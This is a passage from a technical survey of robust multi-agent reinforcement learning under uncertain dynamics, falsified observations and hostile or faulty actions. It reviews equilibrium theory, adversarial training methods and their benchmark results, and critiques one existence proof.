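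Qu and colleagues also prove that the robust value is a lower bound on the value in deployment if the true dynamics lie within the uncertainty set. As stated, the theorem compares exact optimal values. It doesn't bound the error of a trained network, whose estimate of the lower bound may well be too high. They report that their method performed better than non-robust factorisation when conditions differed from training, in tests on a simulated heating and cooling system and on StarCraft.

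For contamination sets, their training rule multiplies the discount factor by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the probability that the arbitrary model applies. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the discount factor falls to 0.855, and the effective planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, shrinks from 20 steps to about 7. This kind of robustness gives distant rewards less weight, which might hurt performance in tasks where the reward comes late.

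### Which errors the later guarantees cover

The theorems of 2024, 2025 and 2026 all concern uncertain dynamics, with the same reward function in training and deployment. Shi and colleagues remark that uncertain rewards could be treated similarly, but their bounds don't cover them. The game of Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall, in which both rewards and dynamics are uncertain, therefore has an existence theorem, but the later guarantees on data and factorisation cover only uncertain dynamics.

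A robust Markov game can treat some action errors as errors in the dynamics. If an error changes the joint action with probability $q$ under a fixed rule, the distribution over next states moves by at most $q$ in total variation, so an uncertainty set of radius $q$ covers the change. With the independent 5% errors of the previous section, the required radius grows from 0.14 for three agents to 0.40 for ten. If the reward depends on the executed action, the error also changes the reward, and this radius doesn't cover that change.

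Observation errors are harder to represent in a robust Markov game. In the games of Shi and colleagues and Farhat and colleagues, every policy takes the true state as input, so the models don't allow for false observations. Qu and colleagues let agents act on partial observations, and their uncertainty sets cover future histories, which include observations. But they assume that all the observations together reveal the true state, and a faulty sensor can violate that assumption.

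## Wrong observations and wrong actions, each on its own

Policies in a robust Markov game take the true state as input, so observation errors need a different model. Han, Su and colleagues (2022) proposed one in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, where every agent has an adversary that controls what that agent sees.

### An adversary at every sensor

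In their state-adversarial Markov game all agents share one reward, and each step runs as follows:

1. Adversary $i$ sees the true state $s$ and shows agent $i$ a state $\rho^i$ from a permitted set $\mathcal{P}^i_s$. The set always contains the true state.
2. Agent $i$ draws its action from $\pi^i(\cdot \mid \rho^i)$.
3. The environment pays the reward and moves on according to the true state and the joint action.

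If $\chi$ is the joint policy of the adversaries, a joint policy $\pi$ of the agents has the worst-case value

$$\bar V_\pi(s) = \min_{\chi} V_{\pi,\chi}(s)$$

For any fixed $\pi$, a single $\chi$ attains this minimum in every state. With $\pi$ fixed, the adversaries face an ordinary Markov decision process in which their actions are the false states and their reward is the team's loss. If $\chi$ is fixed instead, the agents face a Dec-POMDP. The problem is difficult because the adversaries can change $\chi$ whenever the agents change $\pi$.

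Han and colleagues show what can go wrong in a game with two agents, two actions and two states. In the "match" state the agents earn 1 if they choose the same action, and in the "differ" state they earn 1 if they choose different ones. Choosing the same action moves the game to the other state, and choosing different actions keeps it in the same state. The adversaries may show the agents either state at any time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a team that earns 1 at every step has a value of 100.

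| Policy | Worst-case value from the match state | Worst-case value from the differ state |
|---|---|---|
| Match in the match state, differ in the differ state | 0 | 0 |
| Always differ | 0 | 100 |
| Always match | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Both agents toss coins | 50 | 50 |

The first policy is perfect when the agents see the truth, and worthless when the adversaries swap the two states.

No policy in this game is optimal in the usual sense of having the highest value from every state. To earn 100, the highest value from the differ state, the agents would have to choose different actions whatever they saw, even when both saw the match state. But then they would also choose different actions when the game really was in the match state, where they would earn nothing and never leave, while tossing coins would earn 50.

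The game has an equilibrium in which both agents toss coins. The chance of a match is then one half whatever any single agent or adversary does, so nobody gains by deviating alone. Han and colleagues prove by counterexample that an equilibrium need not exist in general. Each state taken by itself has one, but the equilibria for two states may require conflicting behaviour, and agents that cannot tell the states apart cannot follow both.

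Their substitute is the "robust agent policy", which maximises the worst-case value averaged over starting states:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{s_0} \Pr(s_0)\, \bar V_\pi(s_0)$$

Such a policy always exists when states and actions are finite. In the example, let $p$ be the probability of starting in the differ state. Always differing guarantees $100p$ and always matching guarantees about $50.25 - 0.5p$, so differing is better when $p > 0.5$. Reacting to the displayed state can't improve on the better of these two, because the adversaries can display the same state at every step.

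At $p = 0.6$ the robust agent policy guarantees 60 on average, but it earns 100 in 60% of runs and nothing in the rest. The guarantee also depends on knowing where runs will start, because the team would earn nothing if every run in deployment started in the match state.

The problem arises partly because the policies react only to the current display. If every run starts in the match state, the best such policy secures 50.25. A team that could count steps would match once, differ at every later step, and earn 100 without using its sensors. Still, memory does not restore an optimal policy. If the adversaries always show the same display and the agents never see their rewards, two teams that start in different states act alike and stay in opposite states. Only one of them earns the reward at each step, so the values from the two starting states can't add up to more than 100.

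### Training against the false view

Han and colleagues built RMA3C to learn robust policies in larger tasks. It gives each agent an adversary network alongside its policy network and centralised critic. The adversary can shift every coordinate of the observed state by up to a fixed distance. Training updates the policy to increase the return and the adversary to reduce it.

They tested it on particle tasks, with mean rewards per episode as follows. "Learned attack" means the adversary networks from RMA3C's own training.

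| | Cooperative navigation | Keep-away | Physical deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, exact observations | −389 | −8.8 | 3.0 |
| MADDPG, random noise | −488 | −11.2 | 1.2 |
| MADDPG, learned attack | −538 | −14.7 | −1.0 |
| RMA3C, random noise | −390 | −9.0 | 2.5 |
| RMA3C, learned attack | −401 | −9.6 | 1.2 |

The learned attack reduced MADDPG's reward about one and a half times as much as random noise did in cooperative navigation, and more than twice as much in the two tasks with an opponent. In cooperative navigation, RMA3C under attack did nearly as well as MADDPG with exact observations.

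These results probably overstate RMA3C's robustness, because it was tested against the same adversaries it had trained with. A new adversary trained against the finished policies might do more damage. The theory also doesn't cover keep-away or physical deception, where the agents do not share one reward.

### When an equilibrium does exist

Much the same group also published a positive result. He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, allow each agent its own reward $r^i$ and give its adversary $-r^i$. A "robust equilibrium" is then a set of policies from which no agent and no adversary gains by deviating alone, in any state. They prove that one exists, for a discount factor below 1, under five conditions:

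- Rewards are bounded.
- The agents have finitely many states and actions, and the adversaries have finitely many actions.
- The dynamics and reward functions do not change over time.
- In each true state, the adversary's actions and the false states correspond one to one.
- All agents share one reward function.

The last condition excludes competitive games. The proof treats the agents as one player and the adversaries as another, with exactly opposed interests, which works only if all the agents have the same objective. In a zero-sum game between two agents, the adversary that falsifies the first agent's observations in effect helps the second agent, so the players no longer divide into agents on one side and adversaries on the other.

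The existence theorem does not cover agents with different interests, which is a little awkward because He and colleagues chose an equilibrium over a simple worst-case optimum specifically to handle such agents. Their framework can describe these agents, and three of their five main test tasks include them.

The fourth condition is harder to interpret. He and colleagues take it to mean that an adversary with a fixed rule only permutes the states, giving each a new label and losing none, but the condition as written doesn't imply this. In the two-state game, an adversary can have one action for "show the match state" and another for "show the differ state", as the condition requires, and still show the match state every time.

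Han and colleagues attribute the existence result to the stronger reading, in which the adversary's policy itself maps states one to one. If the theorem depends on that reading, it covers sensors that swap two states but not sensors that make them look alike. The second fault seems much more common in practice, because a dirty camera hides differences between scenes and rarely exchanges one scene for another.

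In a close variant of the two-state game, where the state changes only after a reward, He and colleagues ran a Q-learning algorithm that solves for an equilibrium at every step. Its value settled at 49.99, close to the theoretical 50 for agents that choose actions by coin toss. For larger tasks they used RMAAC, a method that trains policy networks against adversary networks. RMAAC beat MADDPG and M3DDPG in almost every task when its own adversaries disturbed the observations, but it beat both in only one of five tasks when the observations were exact.

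They also let the policies see a few recent observations instead of only the latest one. This raised the mean reward in all five tasks, from 5.71 to 7.72 in physical deception but only from −210.4 to −208.2 in cooperative navigation. The improvement fits the argument about memory above, though its size varies a lot.

### Misleading one member of a team

Two years before these theories, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) showed how much harm a single misled agent can do in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a QMIX team to fight a StarCraft battle with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, then attacked the observations of one Stalker. A separate network first learns, by reinforcement learning, which of that Stalker's actions would hurt the team most. The attacker then searches for a small change to the Stalker's observation that makes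 the Stalker choose that action.

The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%. The changes to the observation totaled 8.3 on average, spread over 96 numbers that each range from −1 to 1.

When Lin and colleagues controlled the Stalker directly and made it act at random, the team won 3.4% of its battles, which suggests that little of the damage was due to the cleverness of the attack. The sides are equal, so a team with one useless member fights four against five, and this team had apparently not learned to win that way. The attack mainly shows that false observations can make an agent almost as useless to its team as taking direct control of its actions can.

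A cruder attack that only pushed the victim away from its preferred action left the team with 28.7% of its wins, far more than random actions did. Evidently, changing an agent's action is not the same as harming its team. The learned attack made the Stalker walk off and hide until its allies were nearly beaten. These results come from one map and one victim, and a team with more units to spare might have coped better.

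### Path-finding with false walls

Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, disturbed every agent's view at once and tried to repair the damage. Four agents have 64 steps to reach separate goals on an 8×8 grid. Each sees a 5×5 window with three layers, which show obstacles, other agents and a hint towards its goal. All four use the same memoryless network, trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

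The main attacks can change each entry of the window by at most $\epsilon$. They use the network's gradients to find a change that turns the agent away from its preferred action. Other tests add random noise, flip entries or blank out a layer. The success rate is the share of agents that reach their goals, measured over 30 episodes for each of 21 settings.

| Training | Success without attack | Mean over 21 settings | Worst setting |
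|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% |
| Adv-PPO+MACER | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% |

A success rate of 2.5% means three of 120 agents arrived. An agent with falsified observations steps into a neighbour's path, the neighbour has to wait, and the team jams.

The first recipe, Adv-PPO, replaces about 30% of the training observations with attacked ones and penalises the policy for reacting to small changes in its input. The main penalty is

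$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o+\delta)\big)\right]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the action probabilities move when the observation shifts by $\delta$. The recipe also keeps the version of the network that does best under attack, which is usually not the one that does best on clean inputs. The attacks in training target a frozen copy of the original policy. When Ahmed let the attacked copy change along with the policy, the policy soon became almost deterministic and stopped exploring.

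The second recipe starts from the result of the first. It adds a term from MACER, an image-classification method, that rewards the policy for keeping its preferred action by a clear margin under random noise. Its worst-case success ranged from 72.5% to 84.2% over three runs from the same starting network. Applying this kind of training afterwards, to imitate a finished policy, cut success without attack to 57.5%. The imitator reached situations that the original policy had never visited, and it had learned nothing about them.

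According to Ahmed, the fall to 2.5% came from an attack that takes a single gradient step with $\epsilon = 0.20$. A more thorough attack with the same budget did much less damage. It takes ten steps from each of five random starting points, and even the most damaging of the five left the undefended policy with 72.5% success. The two recipes scored 79.2% and 82.5% under this attack, so the better one's lead over the undefended policy shrinks from 75 points to 10.

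Surprisingly, the more thorough attack does much less harm. Both attacks aim to change the agent's action, regardless of the effect on the team. The single-step attack also produces the same error whenever an agent is in the same situation, so an agent without memory may repeat it until time runs out. The more thorough attack uses random starting points, which vary the error and could let the agent escape. This is only a guess, but it would explain the results.

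A simpler defence would be to round each entry of the observation to the nearest whole number. Every entry of a true observation is 0 or 1, and at $\epsilon = 0.20$ a wall can read as 0.8 and an empty cell as 0.2, so rounding would remove the attack completely. Ahmed adds no processing between sensor and policy, to test training alone. The results are useful as evidence about training, but a warehouse robot is more likely to see a wall that isn't there, which rounding would not correct.

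### Treating partners as opponents

With wrong actions, the agent sees the world correctly but cannot count on its partners, which may be faulty or hostile.

M3DDPG, by Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), prepares agents for this by changing one step of MADDPG. The centralised critic $Q^i$ evaluates agent $i$'s action against the partners' actions that would be worst for agent $i$, instead of those their current policies choose:

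$$\max_{a^i}\ \min_{a^{-i}}\ Q^i(s, a^i, a^{-i})$$

Finding the exact minimum at every update would take too long when actions are continuous. M3DDPG therefore starts from each partner's intended action and moves it one small step in the direction that lowers $Q^i$ fastest:

$$\tilde a^j = a^j - \alpha\, \nabla_{a^j} Q^i(s, a), \qquad j \neq i$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how much hostility the agent expects. At zero the method is MADDPG again.

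Planning for the full minimum, the worst a partner could do, can greatly reduce what a team earns. Suppose two robots can carry a heavy load together, which earns each of them 10, or each can carry a light box alone and earn 1. A robot that goes to the heavy load and finds nobody there earns nothing. The worst partner never turns up, so a robot that plans for the worst takes the light box. If both plan this way, they each earn 1 even though neither is faulty. If instead a robot believes its partner will fail to appear with probability $q$, the heavy load has an expected value of $10(1-q)$, and the robot should go there unless $q$ exceeds 90%.

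EIR-MAPPO, from *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), builds on this second approach. It gives each teammate a hidden type, either cooperative or hostile. An agent updates its belief about these types from what it has seen during the episode and chooses its action based on that belief.

The load-carrying robots show what this can achieve. Say that a loyal partner misses 5% of its appointments, a hostile one misses all of them, and the robot starts with a 10% suspicion. After one missed appointment the probability that the partner is hostile rises to

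$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.69$$

The expected payoff from the heavy load is still about 2.9, so the robot tries again. After two misses in a row, the probability is 98% and the expected payoff falls to 0.2, so the robot turns to the light boxes. It has lost two rounds learning this, whereas a robot that always plans for the worst would have given up the heavy load for good. The belief depends on accurate observations, so a false report of an absence would count against a loyal partner.

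### Attacking the agents that help

A hidden type stays with an agent for the whole episode. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) study a hostile influence that moves from one agent to the next. Their starting point is that earlier attacks mostly hit one agent at a time, so the others could learn to cover for it. The wolfpack attack goes after the ones that cover:

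1. It picks one agent at random and forces it to take the action with the lowest estimated team value.
2. It estimates how each of the other agents would adjust its own action values in response, and selects those with the largest adjustments.
3. For the next three steps it forces these helpers to take harmful actions as well.

A network that predicts the next few states chooses when to begin the attack, favouring moments when it would harm the team most. The defence, WALL, trains a team under this attack. ROMANCE, an earlier defence, trains a team against a varied set of learned attackers that each target one agent at a time. The table shows average win rates over six StarCraft maps for teams based on QMIX.

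| Training | No attack | Random attacks | Learned single-agent attacks | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| QMIX with random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

WALL did better against single-agent attacks than ROMANCE, which had trained for them, and its performance did not drop when there was no attack. In a recorded battle, the agents that were free to act moved up to protect the ones under attack. The averages combine very different results across maps. Under the wolfpack attack, ordinary QMIX won 84.4% of battles on one map but only 10.4% on another, where WALL won 95.0%.

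However, this robustness is to short disturbances. On the map that Lin and colleagues used, QMIX won 39.8% of battles under the wolfpack attack and WALL won 92.2%. When a single Stalker acted at random for the whole battle, QMIX won only 3.4%. Agents hit by a wolfpack attack recover after a few steps and rejoin the fight. Lee and colleagues did not test WALL with a member that stays hostile to the end, and protecting such a member might be a mistake.

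Harsher training did not always make the team more robust. On a map with eight allied units, the defence worked best when the training attack hit three helpers, and learning deteriorated when it hit four. Choosing the first victim at random also produced more robust teams than always choosing the most damaging one, probably because the teams met a wider range of situations.

A follow-up from the same laboratory looks at the links between agents. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeatedly split the team into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$, and measure how strongly the second influences the first. Their measure is mutual information $I$, the amount that one quantity tells about another. With $\tau$ for the shared history, the influence has two parts:

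$$I(o^{G_1}_{t+1}, a^{G_1}_t;\, a^{G_2}_t \mid \tau_t) = I(o^{G_1}_{t+1};\, a^{G_2}_t \mid a^{G_1}_t, \tau_t) + I(a^{G_1}_t;\, a^{G_2}_t \mid \tau_t)$$

The first part is large when $G_2$'s actions change what $G_1$ sees next, and the second is large when the two groups coordinate their actions. One attacker reduces the first part by setting to zero the entries of $G_1$'s observations that reveal the most about $G_2$. In an example with one agent facing a group of seven, it set 35 entries to zero, most of which described the other seven. A second attacker changes actions to reduce the second part. As long as both attackers follow fixed rules, the team faces an ordinary Dec-POMDP and can train with standard algorithms.

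The 2026 paper reports that teams trained this way held up better than teams trained with earlier robust methods, both under a range of attacks and when some agents were missing. Removing an agent simulates a broken robot more closely than making it behave badly for a few steps. But because the method disturbs observations and actions together, these results provide little evidence about robustness to wrong actions alone.

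### What an opponent changes

Planning for hostile actions is realistic in a competitive game, because the opponent in a zero-sum game already looks for the action that hurts the agent most. He and colleagues point out that when such a game has two players with finitely many choices, the worst-case optimum and the Nash equilibrium coincide. An agent that expects the worst from its opponent therefore loses nothing against a strong one. By contrast, the load-carrying robots lose nine tenths of their reward when they make the same assumption about each other.

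An opponent used in training is still only as strong as its own learning has made it. Ahmed cites 2020 work by Gleave and others in which specially trained opponents beat agents that had learned by playing against copies of themselves. An opponent also controls only its own actions, so training against it does not prepare an agent for false observations. The MADDPG agents in keep-away had trained against an adversary that tried to push them away, but the learned observation attack still lowered their score from −8.8 to −14.7.

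In mixed games such as physical deception, an agent needs to trust its partner but not its adversary. M3DDPG trains each agent as if all the others, including partners, were working against it. Han and colleagues report that, with exact observations, M3DDPG scored slightly better than MADDPG in keep-away (−8.5 against −8.8), slightly worse in cooperative navigation (−391 against −389) and clearly worse in physical deception (2.1 against 3.0). Only the last gap is large compared with the spread of the scores, so these results are weak evidence that distrusting partners hurts performance.

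## Several uncertainties in one game: how they combine and what is proved

Apart from those that disturb rewards and dynamics together, the models so far disturb one variable and leave the others exact. A robot team with poor cameras and worn wheels needs a model that covers both faults. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of an agent that misreads a teammate's position and collides with that teammate, and another whose disturbed actions carry it away from its goal. Each error causes a separate failure in their example, but in a real episode the errors also affect one another.

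### One episode of cooperative navigation

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 are on their way to landmarks A, B and C.

1. Agent 1 misreads agent 2's position and takes it to be almost at A. It gives up A and turns towards B.
2. Its motor slips and carries it across agent 2's path.
3. Agent 2 now has a teammate in front of it and nobody is covering A. If it reads agent 1's position correctly, it can take A and save the episode. If it misreads that position, the two may collide or settle on the same landmark.
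4. Agent 3 sees both of them behaving oddly and may leave C to fill the gap.

By step 3 the team is in a state it rarely met in training, and reward noise during training has made the critic's estimates for that state less accurate. If the critic simply averaged rewards with noise of standard deviation 9, the typical error in its average would be about 0.45 after 400 visits to a state and 4.5 after four. A neural network shares information between similar states, so the real difference is probably smaller, but its estimates are still likely to be worst where data is scarce. Reward noise therefore weakens the policy most in the states that observation and action errors lead to.

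### When errors only multiply

Some combinations are much less harmful. Suppose a signal indicates left or right, and a team of two succeeds only if both agents pick the indicated side. Each agent independently misreads the signal with probability 0.1. With this error alone, the team succeeds with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

Now let each agent also slip to the other side with probability 0.1, independently of everything else. An agent ends up on the correct side if it makes neither error or both, because the slip then undoes the misreading:

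$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

The team succeeds with probability $0.82^2 \approx 0.67$. If slips never cancelled misreadings, the probability would be $0.81^2 \approx 0.66$, so the probabilities of avoiding each error roughly multiply. Cancelling matters even less with more actions. With five actions, a slip in a random direction would undo a misreading only one time in four.

A coordinated adversary with the same error rates would allow no cancelling. It would also never waste two errors on the same round, since one is enough to make the team fail. Two kinds of error for each of two agents could then spoil four separate tenths of the rounds, leaving a success rate of 0.60. (In this game the adversary wants to spread its errors out. When two robots pass close to each other, it may want them to coincide.)

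Even that loss is only slightly worse than multiplying the separate effects would predict. But Agrawal and colleagues measured a much steeper loss in cooperative navigation. One of their training methods gave 93% success with observation noise alone and 100% with action noise alone, so multiplication would predict 93% with both, but the measured rate was 60%.

### Errors that are harmless alone

Such a gap can arise because an error at one step can make an error at the next more harmful. For example, an agent might slip off course in 10% of steps and steer back at the next step if it reads its position correctly. It might also misread its position in 10% of steps, which does no harm while it is on course but loses the episode directly after a slip.

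With only one kind of error, this agent always succeeds. With both, the losing sequence begins at any given step with probability 1%, and the chance of avoiding it fifty times is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

An adversary can reduce the worst-case success rate from 100% to 0 with only one action error and one misread state. Therefore, no general formula can convert separate robustness scores into a joint one. A guarantee for the combination must use properties of the task, such as how quickly agents recover.

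Thresholds can have a similar effect within a single step. Suppose two robots can pass each other safely if their position error stays below 2.5 cm. If only the sensors or only the wheels cause errors, and those errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the robots exceed this limit in 1.2% of passes. If both cause errors, and the errors are independent and add up, the standard deviation is 1.41 cm and the failure rate is 7.7%, about three times the rate obtained by multiplying the two success rates. The success rates of Agrawal and colleagues don't show which mechanism caused their loss, and both could have contributed.

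There is some theory on how fast losses can grow. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) considers one agent and an attacker who changes its observations. If these changes move the agent's action probabilities by at most $d$ in total variation, its value falls by at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, d$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. Roughly, one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ counts the steps at which errors occur, and the other counts the later steps that each error can affect.

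The bound extends to a combination of errors. If slips follow a fixed rule and move the probabilities of the executed action by at most $q$, the two errors together move them by at most $d + q$. The bounds therefore add, although the actual losses may not. In the fifty-step example, each error alone causes no loss, but its separate bound is well above zero.

The bound is very loose. At $\gamma = 0.95$ it is $762\,R_{\max}\,d$, while all values lie between $-20R_{\max}$ and $20R_{\max}$, so it gives no information once $d$ exceeds about 5%.

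### The general game

Agrawal and colleagues put all four uncertainties into one Markov game. In addition to the usual elements, it has

- a set $\bar{\mathcal{O}}^i$ of readings $\bar s^i$ that agent $i$ may receive;
- a set $\bar{\mathcal{A}}^i$ of actions $\bar a^i$ that the environment may carry out for it;
- a set $\bar{\mathcal{R}}^i_s$ of possible reward tables in state $s$;
- a set $\bar{\mathcal{P}}_s$ of possible dynamics in state $s$.

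Their Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow, is

$$\bar V^i_*(s^i) = \max_{\pi^i(\cdot \mid s^i)}\ \min_{\substack{\bar P \in \bar{\mathcal{P}}_s,\ \bar R^i_s \in \bar{\mathcal{R}}^i_s \\ \bar s \in \bar{\mathcal{O}}_s}}\ \sum_{a} \prod_{j=1}^{N} \pi^j(a^j \mid \bar s^j) \left( \bar R^i(s, \bar a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s, \bar a)\, \bar V^i_*(s') \right)$$

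The policies take the readings $\bar s$ as input, while rewards and dynamics depend on the true state $s$ and the executed action $\bar a$. Under Definition 1, a joint policy $\pi_*$ is a robust Nash equilibrium if and only if an optimal value function exists and each agent's policy attains the maximum with the other agents' policies held fixed.

The minimum in the equation omits the executed action $\bar a$, although Agrawal and colleagues say in the accompanying text that nature also chooses it, and their proof includes this choice. Adding $\bar a$ under the minimum would not be enough. If nature could pick any $\bar a$ regardless of the chosen action $a$, the expression in brackets would no longer depend on $a$, and every policy would have the same value. Nature has to pick $\bar a$ from a set around $a$, such as all forces within 10% of the commanded force.

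The timing of nature's choice also matters. Suppose an agent earns 1 if the environment carries out "left", and nature may swap left and right. If nature sees the agent's action before deciding, the agent always gets 0, but if nature decides first, the agent can toss a coin and secure an average of one half.

Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, prove that the optimal value for a single agent with a partial view can depend on the order of play and on whether nature may revise its choice. In their example, a delivery drone drifts with a fixed probability if it has a dented blade, but with a changing probability if wind is the cause. In a robust model with full observation, discounting and independent choices for each state and action, the fixed and changing versions have the same value. With partial observation, the values may differ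 because an agent can learn about a fixed fault from its history.

The equation also treats opponents rather strangely, because the minimum for each agent $i$ is taken over the readings of all agents, including its opponents. In physical deception, the adversary doesn't know which landmark is the target. Nature may give it the false reading that leads it there, so the allies have to plan for an adversary whose mistakes always help it. In a team, by contrast, a worst-case method should plan for a partner's most harmful misreading. The keep-away experiments avoid the issue because Agrawal and colleagues disturbed only the agent, not its adversary.

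### What Theorem 1 proves

According to Theorem 1, if a robust Nash equilibrium exists, then an optimal value function exists. Read literally, this follows from Definition 1, which already requires an optimal value function. The appendix attempts something stronger. It defines an operator $\mathcal{L}$ that takes a guess at the value function and returns the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and it sets out to show that

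$$\|\mathcal{L}u - \mathcal{L}v\| \le \gamma\, \|u - v\|$$

for any two guesses $u$ and $v$, where the norm is the largest difference over all states. Such an operator is a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated application then leads to a single function from any starting guess. The argument has three steps:

1. Assume an equilibrium between the policies and nature for each guess, $(\pi^u, \rho^u)$ and $(\pi^v, \rho^v)$, where $\rho$ stands for all of nature's choices.
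2. Under the guess $v$, replacing $\pi^v$ by $\pi^u$ cannot raise the value, and replacing $\rho^v$ by $\rho^u$ cannot lower it. The same holds under $u$ with the roles exchanged.
3. Compare both guesses at the pair $(\pi^u, \rho^v)$. The rewards are the same and cancel, which leaves $\gamma$ times an average of $u - v$.

Agrawal and colleagues call the second step intuitive. It is correct for one agent against nature, but it can fail with several agents, because $\pi^u$ and $\pi^v$ are then joint policies and an equilibrium only rules out gains from one agent switching alone. In the left-and-right game, "both right" earns each agent 1 and "both left" earns each 10. If the first step picks "both left" for $u$ and "both right" for $v$, replacing $\pi^v$ by $\pi^u$ raises the value by 9. The operator's outputs then differ by about 9, however close the two guesses are.

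This is a known difficulty in games where the agents' rewards are neither identical nor opposed. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that replacing Nash equilibria with correlated ones makes each one-step game easy to solve, but does not determine which equilibrium to choose or guarantee contraction.

Fixing the other agents' policies and letting only agent $i$ optimise repairs the proof. The proof then needs no equilibrium, because a max-min can't change by more than the largest change in the quantity inside it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* uses the same kind of inequality for a fixed policy, and Han and colleagues prove the corresponding result for observation errors in teams. If rewards are bounded, the argument works for all four uncertainties.

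Under the repaired theorem, agent $i$'s Bellman equation has exactly one solution for each fixed choice of the other policies. The theorem does not establish that an equilibrium exists, which would require every agent's policy to be a best response to the others. Agrawal and colleagues, who presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop on multi-agent security, leave existence outside its scope and name conditional guarantees as a future aim.

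Q-values also do not, in general, determine a game's equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes a 2005 result in which two games have identical Q-functions but different unique stationary equilibria. No rule that uses only Q-values can find the correct equilibrium in both games, even when nothing is uncertain.

### One response for several states

The Bellman equation has a more basic problem, even with a single agent. It optimizes the policy separately for each true state, but the agent has to respond the same way to any two states that produce the same reading.

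A three-state example from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* shows what goes wrong. The states form a ring, and at each step the agent either stays or moves on to the next state. It earns 1 for leaving state 1 and for staying in state 2 or 3. The attacker can show it any of the three states at any time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the worst-case values are:

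| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When we solve the Bellman equation one state at a time, the best policy is to move on in state 1 and to stay in states 2 and 3, regardless of the reading. The only solution is a value of 100 in every state. No policy in the table achieves this, and no memoryless policy can, because it would have to both move on and stay in response to the same reading.

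Definition 1 requires one policy that attains the maximum in every state, so this game has no robust equilibrium. A game with one agent and exact rewards, actions and dynamics is a special case of the general game. The general game can therefore have a solution to its Bellman equation but no equilibrium, so the converse of Theorem 1 is false.

One could read the equation more narrowly, since the maximum as printed covers only $\pi^i(\cdot \mid s^i)$, the agent's response when it observes the true state. Changing that single response can't help if the attacker can show a different state. The policy of always staying and the policy of tossing a coin then both satisfy the definition, although staying does worse than tossing a coin from state 1 and better from the other two. Under this interpretation equilibria exist, but the "optimal" value is no longer unique.

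The problem does not arise in robust games with uncertain rewards and dynamics when the uncertainty sets are rectangular. *Roping in Uncertainty* (2024) imposes this condition on both sets. Nature's choice in one state then does not restrict its choice in another, and because the agents see the true state, their choices in different states are also separate. False state readings can make an agent's choice in one state restrict its choice in another, even when nature's choices remain independent.

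### Which combinations have an equilibrium

When rewards and dynamics are both uncertain, a 2011 theorem of Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall proves that an equilibrium exists. The theorem assumes discounting and a separate worst case for each agent. If such assumptions change, existence can fail even when only the dynamics are uncertain. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) constructs a zero-sum game with three states and two possible dynamics that has no stationary Nash equilibrium. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) notes that a game with an equilibrium may have no robust equilibrium once its dynamics can vary within an uncertainty set.

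The closest result for observations and actions in a team comes from Li, Guo and colleagues, the developers of EIR-MAPPO. Their agents have partial observations, and an adversary replaces the actions of compromised agents. Li and colleagues treat this replacement as part of the dynamics:

$$\bar P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{\bar a} P(s' \mid s, \bar a)\, \Pr(\bar a \mid a)$$

where the last factor depends on the adversary's policy and on which agents it controls. They prove that an equilibrium exists if the sets of agents, states, observations and actions are finite, the policies are stationary, and the set of possible agent types is compact. The agents may have to randomise. However, the observations follow a fixed rule, so the result covers ordinary sensor noise combined with worst-case actions, and does not allow the attacker to falsify readings as well.

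*SAJA* (2025) defines a team game in which an attacker disturbs both observations and actions. Its main theoretical result bounds the difference between an attack planned one step at a time and the best attack over the whole episode. This bound is useful for designing attacks but does not provide an equilibrium for the agents.

Research on single agents suggests that the number of uncertain variables is a poor measure of difficulty. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) considers a finite list of models that may differ in dynamics, observations and rewards. It shows how to convert any such list into one where only dynamics and rewards differ, or only observations and rewards, without changing the optimal policies. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a related conversion that adds the reading to the state, so that an uncertain reading becomes an uncertain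 transition. With 1,000 states and 1,000 possible readings, this could require a million enlarged states. Even after the conversion, the agent cannot see the true state, which caused the difficulty in the three-state example.

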